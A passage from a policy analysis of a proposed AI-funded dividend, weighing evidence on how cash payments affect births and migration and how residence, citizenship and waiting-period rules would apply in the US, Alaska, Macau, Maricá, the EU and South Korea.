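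They found that a higher allowance for the next child clearly increased births. An earlier version of the paper estimated that the average allowance raised births by 7.8 percent. Income had a small effect, negative for poorer families and positive for richer ones. The allowance also increased births among older women, who have little time left to postpone a birth. This suggests that the cuts reduced the number of children some women ever had.

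Spain paid €2,500 for each baby from mid-2007 until the end of 2010. González and Trommlerová's *Cash Transfers and Fertility* reports that births rose by 3 percent when the payment began, rose briefly by 4 percent after the government announced its end, and fell by 6 percent once it stopped. The announcement came in May 2010, too late to conceive and give birth by December, so the brief rise probably came from women who were already pregnant and decided against an abortion. The final fall was twice the size of the first rise, as would happen if some couples had brought births forward to get the payment. But Spain was in a deep slump with about 20 percent unemployment, which may have made couples wait. The economists found tentative evidence that the payment affected both the timing of births and the total number.

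Poland's child payment most closely resembles a child's share of a dividend, because parents collect it every month until the child turns 18. From April 2016 they received 500 zloty a month, about $1,500 a year, for every child after the first, and poorer families also received it for the first child. According to *Universal Child Benefit and Child Poverty*, births rose by 6 percent nine months after the announcement, at a cost of about $389,000 for each extra birth.

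Poland's total fertility rate rose from about 1.3 in 2015 to 1.45 in 2017, then fell to about 1.1 by 2024, even though the government extended the payment to every first child in 2019 and raised it to 800 zloty in 2024. The decline shows that child payments can't outweigh everything else that makes people have fewer children, but it doesn't prove that they don't work, as critics often claim, because the rate might have fallen even further without them. A 2024 study by Bokun, summarized in the 2025 review *Reversing fertility decline in Japan with foreign pro-natalist policies, 1990–2035*, linked the payments to more births among women aged 31 to 40 and fewer among those aged 21 to 30. Women nearing the end of their childbearing years may have used the money to have a child they otherwise wouldn't have had, while younger women may have felt less hurry.

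The review also covers South Korea, where local governments pay cash grants at birth. One study found that the birth rate rose most among women aged 35 to 39, by 5.9 percent. South Korea still has one of the lowest fertility rates in the world.

The newest evidence comes from Flint, Michigan, where the Rx Kids program began paying families $7,500 for each baby in 2024. Hartley and Jaros found that births in Flint that year were about 7.5 percent above the average for the previous three years, and that births also grew faster in other towns after they joined the program. Their estimates account for families moving in from neighboring towns to collect the money. But most mothers who gave birth in 2024 were already pregnant when the year began. Although some may have known when they conceived that payments were coming, part of Flint's rise probably has another cause.

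### Money that stays the same after another birth

An adults-only dividend doesn't grow when a family has a baby. Baby's First Years tested a payment like this, with a monthly amount that stayed the same however many more children a mother had. Costanzo and colleagues analyzed data from the 957 mothers who answered follow-up surveys.

| | $20 a month | $333 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Had given birth again within two years | 13.0% | 16.4% |
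| Had given birth again within three years | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Average gap before the next birth, for mothers who had one | 22.3 months | 20.5 months |

All three differences could be due to chance. If they are real, they look like a small effect on the timing of births, because the gap between the groups in the second year had mostly closed by the third.

The trial could detect only a difference in births of about 7.5 percentage points or more. A rise as large as Alaska's 13 percent would have been about 3 points here, so the trial can't rule out an effect of that size. Mothers who lived with a partner when the trial began were 7.2 points more likely to have another baby within two years, while those without a partner showed no change. This result is plausible, but the researchers looked at several subgroups and hadn't registered this analysis in advance. The trial also can't measure effects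 on first births, because every participant had just had a baby.

Older American evidence is just as mixed. Costanzo and colleagues report that in the 1970s guaranteed-income experiments, results from one site suggested fewer births, those from another suggested no change, and those from a third were mixed. The payments rose with family size, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of income. When Congress expanded a tax credit for low-paid workers in the 1990s, one study found that some groups of women had more first births, while another found that mothers had their children closer together but didn't have more of them.

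Among the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, Singh, Gemmill and Bruckner (2023) found more conceptions and births after the casino payments began, mostly first births. The tribe holds children's shares in trust, so parents got no extra cash for having a baby. The rise therefore seems to come from the adults' own payments, from jobs at the casino, or from parents valuing a trust fund they couldn't spend. Couples with two tribal members received more than families in Baby's First Years, and the casino payments also went to people who hadn't yet had children.

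### The cost of each extra birth

These payments differ in size and form, but the cost of each extra birth allows a rough comparison. A government pays for every baby, including those whose parents would have had them anyway. If the payment is worth *p* and births rise by a fraction *e*, each extra birth costs:

*C* = *p* × (1 + *e*) / *e*

For Flint, $7,500 × 1.075 / 0.075 comes to about $107,000, the figure Hartley and Jaros report. The table uses the same formula for Quebec and Spain, with exchange rates from the time.

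| Payment | Value for one birth | Rise in births | Cost of each extra birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, families eligible for the full amount | C$8,000 | 25% | about $33,000 |
| Spain, from the fall when payments ended | €2,500 | 6% | about $60,000 |
| Flint | $7,500 | 7.5% | $107,000 |
| Spain, from the rise when payments began | €2,500 | 3% | about $118,000 |
| Poland | about $21,000 | 6% | $389,000 |

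These figures probably understate the cost of each extra child, because some of the births would have happened later anyway. The amounts also come from different decades and are not adjusted for inflation, which makes Quebec look cheaper than it was. The most expensive program spread its money over 18 years, while Spain and Flint paid at birth or within about a year of it. Early cash may therefore persuade people more than a promise of later payments.

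The formula can also be rearranged to estimate how much a payment would raise births. If an extra birth costs *C*, a payment worth *p* should raise births by *p* / (*C* − *p*). For a child's share worth $13,750, the rise would be about 4 percent using Poland's cost per extra birth and about 15 percent using Flint's. Poland is the better guide because its payment has the same form as a dividend. The U.S. total fertility rate is about 1.6, so a 4 percent rise would mean about 0.06 more children per woman, or one more child for every 16 women. If some of those births would have happened later anyway, as in Alaska, the lasting effect would be smaller.

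The method does not work for a $25,000 share. Scaling up Poland's response in proportion to the payment suggests that births would roughly double. Flint's cost per extra birth can't be used for an estimate, because the $344,000 payment is more than three times that cost. The response would depend on things we can't learn from small payments, such as how many people would have a third or fourth child if money were no obstacle. A dividend that large would also probably arrive alongside a steep fall in the demand for workers, so parents might give up less pay by staying home, which could raise births whether or not children held shares.

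### Whether the unit of allocation pays people to have children

There is little sign that parents would have children for the money at $1,000 a year, though people who object to equal child shares often worry about this. The share is $83 a month, less than it costs to feed and clothe most children, and the federal Child Tax Credit already gives many parents up to $2,200 a year per child. Alaska has paid full shares for babies since 1982 without a rise in teenage births. A 4 percent rise in births could come entirely from couples who wanted another child and could now afford one, which many governments would welcome.

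The worry is reasonable at $25,000 a year per child, because parents of four would collect $100,000 a year and some would have a child mainly for the income. If parents received only 30 percent of each child's share and the rest went into a trust, the part they could spend would still be worth about $103,000 per child at birth. They would also know that the child would receive a large sum at 18, and the Cherokee births do not rule out that this would influence them.

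An adults-only dividend could reduce births below their current level only if extra income made people want fewer children, because the payment would not fall when a baby arrived. A couple in the Sanders example would receive $2,620 a year with or without a child. The money would have to support more people after a birth, but so would the couple's wages. Cohen and colleagues found a small negative effect of income on births among poorer Israeli families, but mothers who received more money in Baby's First Years had slightly more births, if anything.

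An adults-only rule would still encourage births less than equal shares would. Families would receive $1,030 less per child each year, and the difference in births would probably be a few percent at most. A government that wants more births could get a larger effect from the same money by paying a supplement for new babies, as Quebec and Flint did, than by spreading a share over 18 years. The effect on births is therefore a weak reason to choose one rule over the other while the dividend is small.

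### How extra births dilute the pool

If children hold shares in a fixed pool, every extra birth lowers the payment to everyone else from the first year. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year. The table is calculated as if a dividend raised births by the stated amount for 18 years and nothing else changed the population of 340 million.

| Rise in births | Extra recipients after 18 years | Yearly loss on a $1,030 share | Yearly loss on a $25,000 share |
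|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.6 million | $8 | $189 |
| 15% | 9.7 million | $29 | $695 |
| 100% | 64.8 million | $165 | $4,002 |

A small dividend would probably raise births so little that most people would not notice the loss in their share. Doubling births would cut every share by 16 percent within 18 years, and the loss would keep growing as the extra children had children of their own.

Dilution would do little to restrain births. If births doubled, a $25,000 annual share would still be worth almost $21,000 after 18 years, which is more than many families spend on a child each year.

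A timing effect, in which women have children earlier without having more in total, also reduces each share, but only once. If every family had its children a year earlier, the number of recipients would rise by about one year's births, or 1 percent, and each share would fall by about $11. Births would then return to their old level.

Alaska had about 437,000 births from 1980 to 2019, or nearly 11,000 a year, according to the Sitka Sentinel's *Alaska PF Pays Dividend of Twin Boys*. At that rate, if the dividend raised births by 13 percent from 1982 to 1988, it added roughly 8,800 children in seven years. Adding them to the 470,897 people who were paid in 1982 would have lowered each share by about 1.8 percent.

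An adults-only rule would delay the dilution for 18 years, until the first extra children came of age. If the dividend were a guaranteed amount instead of a share of a pool, 18 years of 4 percent more births would cost the treasury about $2.6 billion a year at $1,000 a person and $65 billion at $25,000.

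## Residence and citizenship rules

Changing a dividend's residence or citizenship rules can add or remove millions of recipients at once. A government can test whether someone is a citizen, lives in the country legally, has spent enough days there, has lived there for enough years, or intends to stay. Most programs combine several of these tests.

The table applies each test on its own to a U.S. dividend. The presence test requires 183 days in the country last year, and the past-residence test requires residence for the last three years.

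| | Citizenship | Legal residence | Presence | Past residence | Intent to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen who emigrated to Paris ten years ago | Paid | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid |
| Permanent resident who arrived last month | Unpaid | Paid | Unpaid | Unpaid | Paid |
| Undocumented cook who came 15 years ago | Unpaid | Unpaid | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| Nurse in the last month of a two-year work visa | Unpaid | Paid | Paid | Unpaid | Unpaid |
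| Citizen studying in Canada, home for the summer | Paid | Paid | Unpaid | Depends on whether study counts | Paid |

The tests also differ in how easily people can prove that they pass. Citizenship rarely changes, and many people can prove it with a passport or birth certificate. Proving days of presence requires travel records. Officials have to infer intent from evidence such as a driver's license or a lease. A citizen who sleeps in a shelter may pass all five tests but have no documents to prove it.

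### Alaska's rules

To receive Alaska's 2027 dividend, a person must apply between January 1 and March 31, 2027, be a resident on the day they apply, and have been a resident for all of 2026, the "qualifying year." Someone who settles in Alaska on December 20, 2025 can therefore expect a first payment in October 2027, after about 21 months. Someone who arrives about two weeks later, on January 5, 2026, misses that dividend and has to wait until October 2028, about 33 months. Paying newcomers for each month of residence, as the 1980 law would have done, would avoid this.

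To qualify for Alaska's dividend, people must intend to remain in the state as well as live there. A newcomer must have taken at least one step to establish residency before the qualifying year begins, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Immigration* guidance. Under the Alaska Administrative Code's *Establishing and maintaining Alaska residency*, officials look for customary ties to Alaska and none elsewhere, and they give little weight to things that temporary residents routinely do. A student who registers to vote in another state during a campus drive can put her dividend at risk, according to the Division's *Student Eligibility* page.

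**Absences.** A resident can spend up to 180 days of the year outside Alaska for any reason and still qualify for the dividend. Longer absences need a reason from a list of 16, including full-time study, military service, medical treatment, care for a dying relative, service in Congress and training for the Olympics. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Absence Guidelines* also limit additional days away for other reasons to 180 for soldiers, 120 for students and 45 for most others. People claiming one of the 16 reasons must have spent at least 72 consecutive hours in Alaska during the previous two years.

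Alaska applies its list of allowed absences strictly. Griffin (2012), in *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend and Membership in the State's Political Community*, describes a couple who spent their winters in warmer states on doctors' advice because of the husband's vascular disease. The state refused to pay the couple, and the Alaska Supreme Court agreed. The law now excludes treatment "based on a need for climatic change." The court also ruled against Patrick Church, who spent only 91 days of a year in Alaska because he was caring for his sick mother. It reasoned that a fixed limit made eligibility easier to determine. By the time of that ruling, in 1999, legislators had changed the law to allow long absences to care for a parent with a life-threatening illness, but Church's claim was for the 1993 dividend.

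Alaska presumes that a person who has been away for more than 180 days in each of five consecutive years is no longer a resident. To rebut this, the person must show at least 30 days in Alaska over those five years and an intent to return. A military couple who had kept their Alaska licenses, vehicle registrations and property failed this test because they hadn't spent enough days there. *Jones v. State, Department of Revenue* (2020) summarizes the ruling against them, in which the court held that other ties couldn't replace physical presence.

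**Noncitizens.** Alaska Statutes' *Eligibility* (2024) and the division's immigration guidance allow payments to citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. Undocumented residents can't qualify, nor can workers whose visas require them to keep a home abroad, however long they stay. Arturo and Tomas Cosio received dividends in 1985 and 1986 while living in Alaska illegally. The state refused them in 1987 and demanded the earlier money back. They argued that they met the law's definition of a resident at the time because they lived in Alaska and intended to stay, but the Alaska Supreme Court sided with the state, as Griffin recounts.

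**Prisoners.** A person loses the dividend for any year in which an Alaska court sentences them for a felony, or in which they are in prison for one. People in prison for a misdemeanor also lose it if they have a prior felony or two prior misdemeanors. The forgone money doesn't raise anyone else's share. Under the 2021 statutes reproduced by the Alaska Department of Revenue, officials move it into a separate account, and 79 to 88 percent of what legislators spend from that account goes to the prison system. Most of the rest goes to crime victims and the groups that help them.

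**Proof and enforcement.** Applicants certify their own residency, and officials can check it against other agencies' records. A person can prove a 72-hour visit with boarding passes, ferry tickets or receipts, which must be in their own name. The department must by law help applicants who struggle because of language, disability or poor transport. The law doesn't list lack of a fixed address as a reason for help, although homeless people may need it most.

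Someone who recklessly misstates a fact on an application can lose that dividend and the next five, and be fined up to $3,000. At the 2026 rate, this totals up to $9,000. The penalty is much lighter for a person who has moved away, because she wouldn't have qualified for the next five dividends anyway. Someone criminally convicted of a false certification must repay every past dividend and can never receive another. People who think the state has wrongly refused them can appeal for $25, which they get back if they win.

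Residents can report one another through a public tip line, and the division's *Report Fraud* page says that fraud reduces their own dividend. That is true when a fixed pool is divided among recipients, but not when each recipient is guaranteed a set amount. According to Brooks, most fraud cases involve Alaskans, but in a rarer case a Pennsylvania man admitted trying to steal seven people's 2022 dividends, worth almost $23,000.

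### Paying more for each year of residence

Alaska's first dividend law, which would have paid $50 for each year of residence since 1959, had no waiting period. A couple sued, arguing that the plan denied them equal protection of the laws and burdened their right to move to Alaska. A trial judge agreed, but a divided Alaska Supreme Court reversed the ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court halted the payments while it considered the case, then struck the law down by eight votes to one in June 1982.

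Chief Justice Warren Burger began by distinguishing the plan from the waiting periods in earlier cases, after which newcomers received the same as everyone else. Alaska instead divided people it accepted as genuine residents into permanent classes. Even someone born in Alaska in 1962 would always have received two years' worth less than someone who was born or moved there in 1960. At the first year's rate of $50 per year of residence, the gap would have been $100.

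The court applied its most lenient test, asking whether these distinctions rationally served a legitimate purpose. One of the three purposes Alaska offered was to encourage people to stay, but a payment for living in Alaska in 1965 couldn't change what anyone did that year. Burger added that newcomers are more likely to leave than established residents, so a state trying to keep people would pay newcomers more. Another was careful management of the fund, which also failed to explain payments for years before the law existed.

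The justices held that the state's remaining purpose, rewarding residents for past contributions, was not legitimate. If a state could pay dividends by length of residence, they asked, what would stop it from setting university tuition, taxes or access to government jobs the same way? The opinion also quoted an Alaska legislator who pointed out that newcomers built the pipeline that produced the money.

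The majority left open whether Alaska could reward only future years of residence. In a separate opinion by William Brennan, four justices doubted that it could, because people who moved would start again with no seniority in each new state. Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result and objected that the plan put newcomers in an inferior position, but she thought rewarding contributions could be reasonable, as with payments to long-serving volunteers. William Rehnquist, the only dissenter, would have left the decision to Alaska.

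Legislators passed the equal dividend 11 days before the ruling as a backup in case the state lost, according to *What were the original arguments for the Permanent Fund dividend?* (Groh, 2019). Groh worked on the bill as a legislative assistant. The backup is why the state could send the first checks that summer. In *Schafer v. Vest*, the Alaska Supreme Court also applied the ruling to a bonus for older Alaskans that required 25 years of residence.

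### Waiting periods and cash that people can carry away

*Zobel* concerned permanent classes of residents. In *Saenz v. Roe* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a temporary distinction, California's rule limiting newcomers' welfare payments for their first year to what their previous state would have paid. A family of three from Louisiana would have received $190 a month instead of $641.

The justices struck this down by seven votes to two. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the right to travel includes the right of people who settle in a new state to be treated like its other citizens. California wanted to save about $10.9 million a year, but it could have saved as much by cutting everyone's payment by 72 cents a month. Congress had approved rules like California's in 1996, but the justices held that Congress couldn't authorize states to violate the Fourteenth Amendment, and that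 the amendment's guarantee of citizenship limits the federal government too.

The opinion left an exception for a "readily portable benefit," such as a divorce or a college education, which a person could obtain during a short stay and then enjoy at home, and cash is at least as portable as either of these.

In *Heller v. State of Alaska, Department of Revenue* (2013), the Alaska Supreme Court upheld a rule that residents must live in Alaska for six months before a long absence can be excused. Richard Heller, a soldier, arrived in June 2005, registered to vote and got an Alaska driver's license. The Army sent him to Iraq 58 days after he arrived and kept him there for 16 months, so the state refused him the 2007 dividend. The majority held that the rule was a reasonable way to check that people intended to stay. They noted that the dividend can be spent anywhere, and that a person who moves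 to Alaska gives up no similar payment from another state.

Two justices dissented. They argued that Heller had already proved he was a resident, so the six-month requirement was a waiting period imposed on only some residents. They added that officials could have examined his ties individually. The dissent is more convincing about Heller himself, whom nobody accused of pretending to be a resident, but the majority has the better practical argument, since checking the sincerity of every seasonal worker would be slow and expensive.

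A state that created its own AI dividend couldn't pay people more for having lived there longer, at least for years before the law. It also couldn't limit newcomers to what their old state paid. A waiting period of about a year would probably survive if the dividend resembled Alaska's. It would be harder to defend for a monthly payment that people needed for rent and food, because they would spend most of it in the state, as with welfare. The argument that newcomers give up no other payment would also fail if many states paid dividends, because someone moving between those states would lose the old payment at once and wait a year or more for the new one.

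For a federal dividend, moves between states wouldn't matter. Congress has more freedom than states to exclude noncitizens. The Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that states couldn't deny welfare to legal immigrants because of their citizenship, but in 1976 it let Congress require five years' residence before older immigrants could join part of Medicare, the public health insurance program. In 2022 it allowed Congress to exclude residents of Puerto Rico from Supplemental Security Income, although they are U.S. citizens. A dividend for "everyone in America" could therefore leave out about three million citizens unless the law named the territories. A federal version of Alaska's 1980 plan would be harder to defend, since any citizen with shorter residence would have a strong case under the reasoning in *Zobel* and *Saenz*.

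### Macau and Maricá

Macau, a Chinese territory that earns most of its public revenue from casinos, pays long-established residents more. Its Wealth Partaking Scheme, which started in 2008, gives permanent residents 10,000 patacas a year (about $1,250) and non-permanent residents 6,000 (about $750). Most people who move there can become permanent residents after seven years, so the difference is temporary, unlike the classes in *Zobel*. Over those seven years, a newcomer receives about 4,000 patacas less a year, or 28,000 less in all.

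Through 2024, Macau paid everyone with a resident's identity card, wherever they lived. About 748,000 people benefited that year (Macao News, 2025). According to *Gov't enforces restrictions on cash handouts* (Marques, 2025), the government then responded to a public outcry about payments to people living elsewhere. Since 2025, recipients have generally had to spend at least 183 days of the previous year in the territory.

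The new 183-day rule came with many exceptions. Under the Macao SAR Government's *The Executive Council completed the discussion on the draft Administrative Regulation*, time away for university, hospital treatment, public service and certain jobs counts as time in Macau, as does time away for residents aged 65 or over who have retired to mainland China. People under 22 can qualify through a parent, and disabled residents who receive certain benefits are exempt. Wong (2026), in *2026 cash handouts to start on July 1*, reported that the amounts and the rule stayed the same in 2026, with a new exception for people working elsewhere to support family in a neighboring mainland zone.

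The Macau Daily Times' *Over 1,000 applications rejected in 2025 cash handout scheme* reports that more than 56,000 people applied under the exceptions for the 2025 payment, and officials approved over 53,000, or about 95 percent. Nearly 30 percent of those approved worked in nearby mainland cities, and about 28 percent were older people living on the mainland. Officials turned down emigrants with no family left in Macau. The approvals show how many people with real ties to a place can fail a simple count of days, and Macau has since begun using other agencies' records to approve about 10,000 such people automatically. The approval rate doesn't measure how many people the rule excluded, because those with no valid reason for an exception had little reason to apply.

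Counting days is practical in Macau because the territory is small and its border officers record residents' crossings. It would be harder in the United States, where people can drive to Canada or Mexico and back without leaving a complete record that a benefits office could use.

Maricá, a Brazilian city near Rio de Janeiro, funds a basic income from oil royalties and limits it to people with at least three years' residence and a low or moderate household income. By the end of 2019 it was paying about 42,500 people, roughly a quarter of the population, 130 reais a month each. The city pays in mumbucas, a local digital currency that people can spend only at participating businesses in Maricá, which makes the payment much less attractive to someone who keeps an address there but lives elsewhere.

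Under the three-year rule, a poor family that moves to Maricá for work goes without the payment during the years when it is still finding a home and steady jobs. A local currency doesn't make newcomers wait, and it gives the city some protection against claims by people who live elsewhere. But it also restricts what recipients can buy, which is a serious drawback for a dividend justified as each person's own property.

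### Free movement in the European Union

A member state of the European Union would have difficulty copying either Alaska's rules or Maricá's. EU citizens can live in another member state for three months without conditions. After that they generally need to be working, studying, looking for work or able to support themselves, and after five years they can stay permanently. While they live there legally, the host country must usually treat them like its own citizens.

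Suppose Ireland paid every resident €1,000 a year from taxes on AI companies. A Polish nurse working in Dublin would have a strong claim from her first day, because EU law gives workers the same "social advantages" as national workers, and judges have read that phrase to include benefits that people receive simply for living in a country. A three-year waiting period would be open to legal challenge even if it also applied to Irish citizens, because Poles would be far more likely to fail it. Ireland would have to show that three years was no longer than necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as checking for a real connection to the country.

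Italy's "citizenship income," a means-tested benefit it has since replaced, required ten years' residence. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Italy couldn't apply this requirement to non-EU citizens with long-term resident status, which people can get after five years. In 2025 Italy's constitutional court cut the general requirement to five years.

Governments have more freedom to exclude EU citizens who don't work. They can refuse social assistance during the first three months, and judges have let them require legal residence after that. But a flat dividend might not count as social assistance, because it doesn't depend on need. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that Germany couldn't deny child benefit to newly arrived EU citizens who had made their home there, because that benefit didn't depend on need either. A dividend large enough to live on could also undermine the requirement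 that newcomers support themselves.

People who work in one country and live in another also complicate residence rules. Nearly half of Luxembourg's workers commute from France, Belgium or Germany. In 2013 the Court of Justice ruled against a law that denied student aid to these workers' children because they lived outside Luxembourg. If judges treated a dividend the same way, Luxembourg might have to pay many people who had never lived there. It could reduce that risk by providing services instead of cash, or by agreeing to share the cost with neighboring countries.

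### Why the boundary should be national

Residence rules assume that a country should pay only people connected to it. That assumption needs a reason if the case for an AI dividend is that companies built their systems from humanity's work. A Nigerian novelist's books and a Brazilian programmer's code could be in the same training data as an American's work. People have long raised the same problem with oil. One question in an article from the Basic Income Earth Network, which promotes basic income worldwide, is whether the earth's resources should belong equally to everyone, and not only to those born on top of them.

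The usual reply is that only governments can tax, and no government can tax on the world's behalf. The US government can take shares in an American AI company, but the Nigerian government can't. This explains why the money would pass through the US government, but the power to collect money doesn't settle who deserves it, since a government could use that power to pay only its own supporters.

A stronger reply is that the United States contributed more than training data. American taxpayers paid for courts, power grids and much of the research behind AI, and some of them live beside the data centers, so they have a claim that a reader in Lagos doesn't. This justifies a national share of the money, though not necessarily all of it, because AI companies also depend on chips from Taiwan, chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and customers everywhere. The same argument supports paying immigrants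 who live in the United States, including undocumented ones, since they also pay taxes and put up with the data centers.

Other countries can raise some money themselves by taxing AI sales to their residents, much as France and Britain tax large digital companies' local revenue. But a poor country with few paying customers would collect little.

A further, political reply is that voters would bear the cost of foreign payments and would probably abolish the whole program if most of the money went abroad. Some philosophers add that people owe more to members of their own society, with whom they share laws and taxes, than to strangers. That is a good reason for a country to spend its own money at home. It doesn't justify keeping money that belongs to someone else, just as a father may favor his own children but may not spend his neighbor's wages on them.

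Whether to limit the dividend to one country therefore depends on what kind of payment it is. If it comes from ordinary taxation, a national limit is defensible, and most countries already set one for pensions and child benefits. If it is a royalty on humanity's work, as Sanders's bill and Talarico's speech suggest, excluding people abroad contradicts the reason for paying it.

Few proposals extend beyond one country. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would pay adults abroad, but far less than it would pay Americans. In 2020 a group of researchers, mostly at Oxford, proposed a "windfall clause," under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away a growing share of any extraordinarily large profits for the benefit of humanity. This wouldn't need a world government, but companies would have to make the promise while the profits still seemed unlikely, and someone would have to choose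 the recipients. World, a cryptocurrency project that Altman co-founded, has given tokens to people in many countries who let a device scan their irises, which stops anyone from claiming twice. The tokens aren't a share of AI profits, but the scans are one way to identify recipients without using nationality. They are also politically risky, and regulators in several countries have restricted them.

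Dividing the $350 billion behind Sanders's estimate equally among the world's 8.3 billion people would give each about $42 a year, or two weeks' income at the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. A payment limited to the poorest people would cost Americans much less. If a tenth of the pool went to the roughly 800 million people below that line, each would get about $44, and the payment to each U.S. resident would fall from about $1,030 to $926.

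## Effects on migration

A dividend that only residents receive gives outsiders a reason to come and residents a reason to stay. The strength of these incentives depends on the size of the payment, how long people expect to collect it and what else changes when they move.

### When a dividend makes a move worthwhile

Suppose a woman is thinking of moving to a state that pays a dividend and expects to stay for *n* years. She comes out ahead if:

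(*d* + *w* − *h*) × (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ) / *r* > *M*

*d* is the yearly dividend, *w* is how much more she would earn each year after tax, *h* is how much more she would pay for housing each year, and *r* is the interest rate. *M* is the one-off cost of moving, including the value she places on staying near friends and family.

At 3 percent interest, $1,000 a year over a five-year stay is worth about $4,580 on the day she arrives. A waiting period that removes the first payment cuts this by about a fifth, to $3,610. Suppose she would earn $800 a year more in the new state and pay $300 a year more in rent, a gain worth $2,290 over five years, and that moving would cost her $6,000. Without a dividend, she stays. All five payments would raise the gain to $6,870, so she would move, but with the waiting period it would be only $5,900, so she would stay. The dividend changes her decision only because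 she was already close to moving. At a moving cost of $10,000, she would stay under any of these rules.

A waiting period discourages short stays much more than long ones.

| Planned stay | Value with no waiting period | Value without the first payment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $1,913 | $943 | 51% |
| 5 years | $4,580 | $3,610 | 21% |
| 20 years | $14,877 | $13,907 | 7% |

Alaska's wait is longer than this. Someone who settles there in early January and leaves after five years collects three payments, which at $1,000 each would be worth about $2,690 in present value. The wait slightly strengthens an existing resident's reason to stay, because a resident who gives up her home there and later returns has to wait again.

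The unit of allocation also affects who moves. With equal shares per person and no waiting period, a couple with two children would collect about $18,300 over five years, four times as much as a single adult. Their moving costs would be higher too, but probably not four times higher, since the family can share one truck and one rental deposit, so equal shares attract families with children most strongly. If only adults held shares, the family would get about $9,160, and with a flat sum per household it would get no more than the single adult.

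### Dilution and rents

Suppose a city of 100,000 people divides a fixed pool of $1 billion a year equally, paying each person $10,000, and outsiders keep moving in as long as the dividend is above $4,000. The population would grow to 250,000, and the original residents would lose 60 percent of their payments. If the city instead guaranteed $10,000 a person, the payment would not fall as people arrived, so it would keep attracting them. At 250,000 people, the dividend would cost $2.5 billion a year.

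Newcomers would push up rents. If tenants pay an average of $9,000 a year per person and rents rise by 5 percent, each tenant pays $450 more on average, nearly half of a $1,000 dividend. A homeowner keeps the whole dividend and also owns a more valuable house. In a town where nobody can build, newcomers would bid up rents until moving there gained them nothing, and landlords would end up with much of the money. Where building is easy, rents would rise less and the population would grow more.

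### Alaska

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many people the dividend has brought to Alaska or kept there. Guettabi's review of research on the dividend listed migration among the effects that researchers still needed to understand better, according to Alaska Business' *What We Know About the Effects of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (2019). The oil boom and crash make the dividend's effect on migration as hard to isolate as its effect on marriage.

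The closest study, *A Spatial Panel Analysis of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend's Role*, covers moves between Alaska's boroughs, its equivalent of counties, from 2001 to 2023. After allowing for population, unemployment and wages, it found no clear link between the size of the dividend and the number of moves. But residents receive the same dividend wherever they live in Alaska, so it gives them no reason to prefer one borough to another. A larger dividend could only help people pay for a move they already wanted to make. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether people move to Alaska for the money.

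Alaska has unusually good migration records because most residents apply for the dividend every year and give an address. The main gap is newcomers, the people most relevant here. The records miss them until they qualify and never capture those who leave before then, according to the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *Alaska Migration Data*. The department's magazine, *Alaska Economic Trends* (2022), shows that soldiers also apply less often than other residents, and that newcomers of every age stay for less time than they did in 1990. People who expect a short stay have less reason to come for the dividend.

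The largest dividend, $3,284 in 2022, offers a rough test of whether the payments attract people to Alaska. It was worth about $3,800 in 2026 dollars, according to *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026), compared with about $1,040 for the 1984 dividend. Anyone it attracted that autumn had to live in Alaska for all of 2023 and could first collect in 2024. The number of recipients rose by only 135 between 2023 and 2024, and more people left Alaska than moved there in every year from 2013 to 2024. A large effect on migration seems unlikely given these figures, but a modest one is possible, because even more people might have left without the dividend. One large payment also gives people little reason to expect another.

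### South Korea's rural basic income

South Korea provides much better evidence. In February 2026 its government began paying residents of ten shrinking rural counties 150,000 won (roughly $100) a month for two years, backdated to January. Two of the counties pay 200,000 won. The money comes as local vouchers that people must spend within three to six months, mainly in their own town or township. Seven more counties began paying in August. By the end of October 493,084 people had applied and the government had paid out 516.8 billion won (roughly $350 million), according to ministry figures in Financial News' *17개 군에 월 15만원 풀었더니…인구·가맹점 늘고 창업도 활기* (2026). Kim Deok-jun (2026) reported in *농어촌 기본소득 19개군 새로 참여…경남은 산청 1곳 선정* that another 19 counties will join in 2027.

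Newcomers can qualify quickly. They register an address in the county and apply after living there for 30 days. They receive the first three months' payments together once officials confirm 90 days of actual residence.

The counties' populations rose almost at once. *농어촌기본소득 시범지역의 인구 추세 변화와 의의* (Shim and Kim 2026), a paper from the government-funded Korea Rural Economic Institute, compares registered populations in September 2025, just before the government chose the first counties, with those in June 2026. The ten counties grew from 318,841 people to 334,547, or 4.93 percent, while the population of 33 counties that applied but were not chosen fell by 0.33 percent. If the ten counties' population had changed at the same rate as that of the 33, they would have had about 16,800 fewer people in June 2026.

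Counties that applied and lost are a sensible comparison because their officials also wanted the program. They may still have differed from the winners in other ways, and Shim and Kim present their figures as descriptive, not as an estimate of the program's effect. The timing is stronger evidence that the program increased arrivals. Three of the ten counties were added in December 2025, six weeks after the first seven. Adult arrivals in those three stayed close to their usual 508 a month in October and November, then rose to 2,647 in December.

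Some counties outside the pilot paid their residents vouchers from their own budgets, which lets Shim and Kim compare different rules for newcomers.

| Payment | Counties | Population change, September 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly for two years, newcomers eligible | 10 | +4.93% |
| One-off, newcomers eligible | 2 | +2.46% |
| One-off, existing residents only | 15 | −0.54% |
| None | 30 | −0.67% |

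Migration was about the same in counties that paid only existing residents as in counties that paid nothing, even when the payment was 300,000 won a person. The chance to qualify for a payment drew people in. Two counties are too few to measure the effect of a one-off payment open to newcomers, but one of them, Goesan, announced 500,000 won for anyone registered there by December 31, 2025. That month 2,878 people moved in, nearly 13 times the usual number. Departures then rose, and by June Goesan had kept only 67 percent of its initial gain.

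Departures from the pilot counties from December to May were 15 percent below the average for the same months of the previous three years, compared with 3 percent below in counties that applied but were not selected. The larger drop in the pilot counties is probably partly because people lose the monthly payment when they move away. The payments are due to end in December 2027, and departures after that will show whether the effect lasts.

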